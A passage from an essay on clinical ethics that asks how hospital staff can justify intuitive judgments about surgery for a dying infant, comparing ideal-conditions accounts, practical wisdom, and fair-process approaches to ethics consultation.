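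Decisions under uncertainty raise a further difficulty. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will certainly bring partial relief. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and one will kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The first drug is obviously the right choice in her position, even though she would prescribe the cure if she knew which drug it was.

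The girl's doctors could make the opposite mistake to a reckless prescriber's. If nine in ten such infants die within a year, the most likely verdict of someone who knew the girl's future might be against surgery, yet a one in ten chance of a longer life might be worth taking. Davis could avoid this mistake by supposing that people under ideal conditions know the true odds but not the outcome. The staff would then face their original question of how large a chance justifies how much pain.

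### Values that cannot be compared

Some cases might stay hard under any conditions because neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incomparable, which is a stronger claim than that they have no common unit of measurement. They often test for incomparability by slightly improving one option. Suppose the staff, fully informed, cannot say whether eight mixed months with surgery would be better or worse for the girl than an earlier, more comfortable death. If the two options were equal, adding one pleasant afternoon to the eight months would make surgery better. If the staff still can't choose after that addition, the options were probably not equal.

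A skeptic could answer that one option is better and the staff can't see which. But under ideal conditions they are supposed to be able to see it, so a defender of Davis who gives this answer must explain why they still can't.

Davis has a more promising reply, which is that the easy intuition under ideal conditions might be that either decision is permissible. This would fit Gert's view that some moral questions have several acceptable answers, and it would let the staff follow the parents' wishes without deciding whether surgery would be better for the girl. But the staff would then no longer be using the procedure to find the one verdict they would reach if they knew more. They would also need to tell a case with two acceptable answers from a case with one answer that they haven't found, although both feel the same to a committee that can't decide.

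Davis's account therefore works best where ignorance, haste or prejudice makes a case hard. It gives much less support to a verdict that depends on how to weigh the girl's pain against a few months of life.

### Practical wisdom and trained perception

Another way to defend an intuition is to point to the person who has it. Aristotle thought that people with practical wisdom, which they gain through experience and good character, can see what a situation requires. Bioethics Today's *Clinical Health Care Ethics* similarly describes experienced clinicians as people who size up a situation, pick out what matters, consider what might count against it, and decide.

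Good evidence supports trained intuition in some fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition mentions Gary Klein's research on how experienced neonatal nurses, firefighters and chess players make decisions. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition*, which discusses a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton, offers an explanation. People build mental models that predict and evaluate their options, but are often aware only of the resulting sense of what to do. If so, a nurse who cannot explain why an operation seems wrong may still be responding to a real problem.

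But nurses and chess players learn from their mistakes. A nurse who senses that an infant is developing an infection will usually find out within days whether she was right. A doctor who senses that surgery would be wrong may see how much the infant suffers, but he cannot test whether the suffering was worth it. Families' later gratitude or regret helps somewhat, though grateful parents can be wrong about what was good for their child. Experience should therefore improve his predictions about the girl more reliably than his judgment of what those predictions justify.

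Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, want ethics consultants to develop practical wisdom and use it openly. They complain that consultants now try to set aside their own moral judgments when helping others clarify their values, an approach that treats a decision as ethical merely because someone freely chose it. Frush and Curlin want consultants to recommend what is good for the patient and to regard their training as moral formation. They think consultants should share medicine's goal, the patient's health, which Frush and Curlin define in Leon Kass's words as "the well-working of the organism as a whole".

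A goal of this kind gives a consultant grounds to object when a family and a doctor happily agree on something harmful, but it gives less guidance about the girl. Surgery could make her esophagus work, but her body as a whole will never work well. Frush and Curlin accept that doctors can pursue health in a diminished form, for example near the end of life. One consultant could conclude that surgeons should give her what health they can, and another that they should not cut into a dying child to repair one part of her. Both might be experienced and kind, and the parents, who have known them for two days, have no way to tell which is wiser.

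### Fair process and accountable expertise

If nobody can prove their own wisdom, we may be tempted to look for authority in how people reach a decision. According to *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, many writers want ethicists to facilitate or mediate because they doubt that anyone has privileged insight into right and wrong.

The philosopher Lisa Rasmussen proposed a more active role for ethicists in 2016. She thinks they should make recommendations, but not as experts in ethics, because people disagree too deeply about the foundations of morality for anyone to claim that expertise. Hospital decisions also involve legal, financial, psychological and personal considerations, and she thinks ethicists can help people make better decisions about all of these together. An ethicist can justify a recommendation, at least in part, by listing the factors that matter in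 consultations and showing that she has investigated each one. Rasmussen admits this justification is prosaic but thinks it is the best available.

The list does make the ethicist accountable. The girl's parents can ask whether the ethicist found out what another hospital could offer, and if she didn't, they can fairly complain without having to assess her character. But an ethicist could investigate every factor on the list and then recommend either course. To judge which recommendation is better, she would need a moral standard that the list does not contain. Rasmussen could answer that she claims only that investigated decisions are usually better than careless ones. That is surely true, and it is close to what Davis can defend about procedures.

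Facilitators need moral standards too. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities tells them to seek agreement within the range of ethically acceptable options. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* points out that somebody has to decide what falls within that range. The examination for consultants is based on documents that make firm moral claims, such as that US states should end religious exemptions from child neglect laws.

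According to *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, the Society also evaluates consultations by whether their results match established ethical standards. These standards give ethicists something definite to know. But the Society's own example, the standard that doctors should tell patients about errors that seriously harmed them, is one it calls relatively new. Doctors who kept quiet before then did not act rightly just because no standard condemned them. The National Academies similarly say it would be odd for a commission to declare, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to forgo life-sustaining treatment.

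A fair process can give the girl's parents a reason to accept a decision they think is mistaken, because the staff listened to them and can account for what they did. It gives them little reason to think the decision is correct. Advice from someone with practical wisdom would give them that reason, if they could recognize such a person. When several options are acceptable, a fair process may be all that anyone needs, and the parents can choose. But the staff must first judge whether refusing surgery is one of those options, and they can't settle that by following a fair process.

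### Keeping procedures simple

Davis concluded from his account that decision procedures should be simple and easy to use, because many clinical ethicists have neither the time nor the philosophical training to produce elaborate justifications. He thought the procedures should provide whatever justification people can achieve in a hospital, and that philosophers demand more because they worry too much about intuition. This advice makes sense if a procedure is a heuristic, since a rough method that a tired team can finish in time is more useful than a better one it abandons.

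*Deference or critical engagement* makes a related allowance for clinicians who have too little time to think a problem through. They may have to rely on widely accepted ethics guidance, although it would be better if they developed their own moral understanding.

A procedure with fewer questions leaves more to unexamined judgment, which is what Richardson and Veatch objected to in intuitive balancing. Haste also tends to silence the people Jaggar and Tobin worry about. For example, a night nurse may not speak in a meeting limited to twenty minutes, though the surgeon probably will.

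Still, a simple procedure can include stated reasons, because Richardson's demand for publicity requires honesty about the grounds of a decision, not a complete theory. The girl's doctors could write: "Her heart defects cannot be repaired. Surgery on her esophagus would be painful and would probably give her a few months at most. We judged that the pain outweighs those months, and two of us disagreed." This takes a minute to write, and the parents can see which claims they can check with another cardiologist and which one is a judgment they may reject.

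How much more the staff should investigate depends on how long they can wait. A doctor deciding at night whether to resuscitate a patient has to rely on a few questions and her experience. If the girl's doctors can keep her comfortable and nourished through a drip for several days, they have time to scan her heart, call another hospital and ask the night nurse what she thinks.
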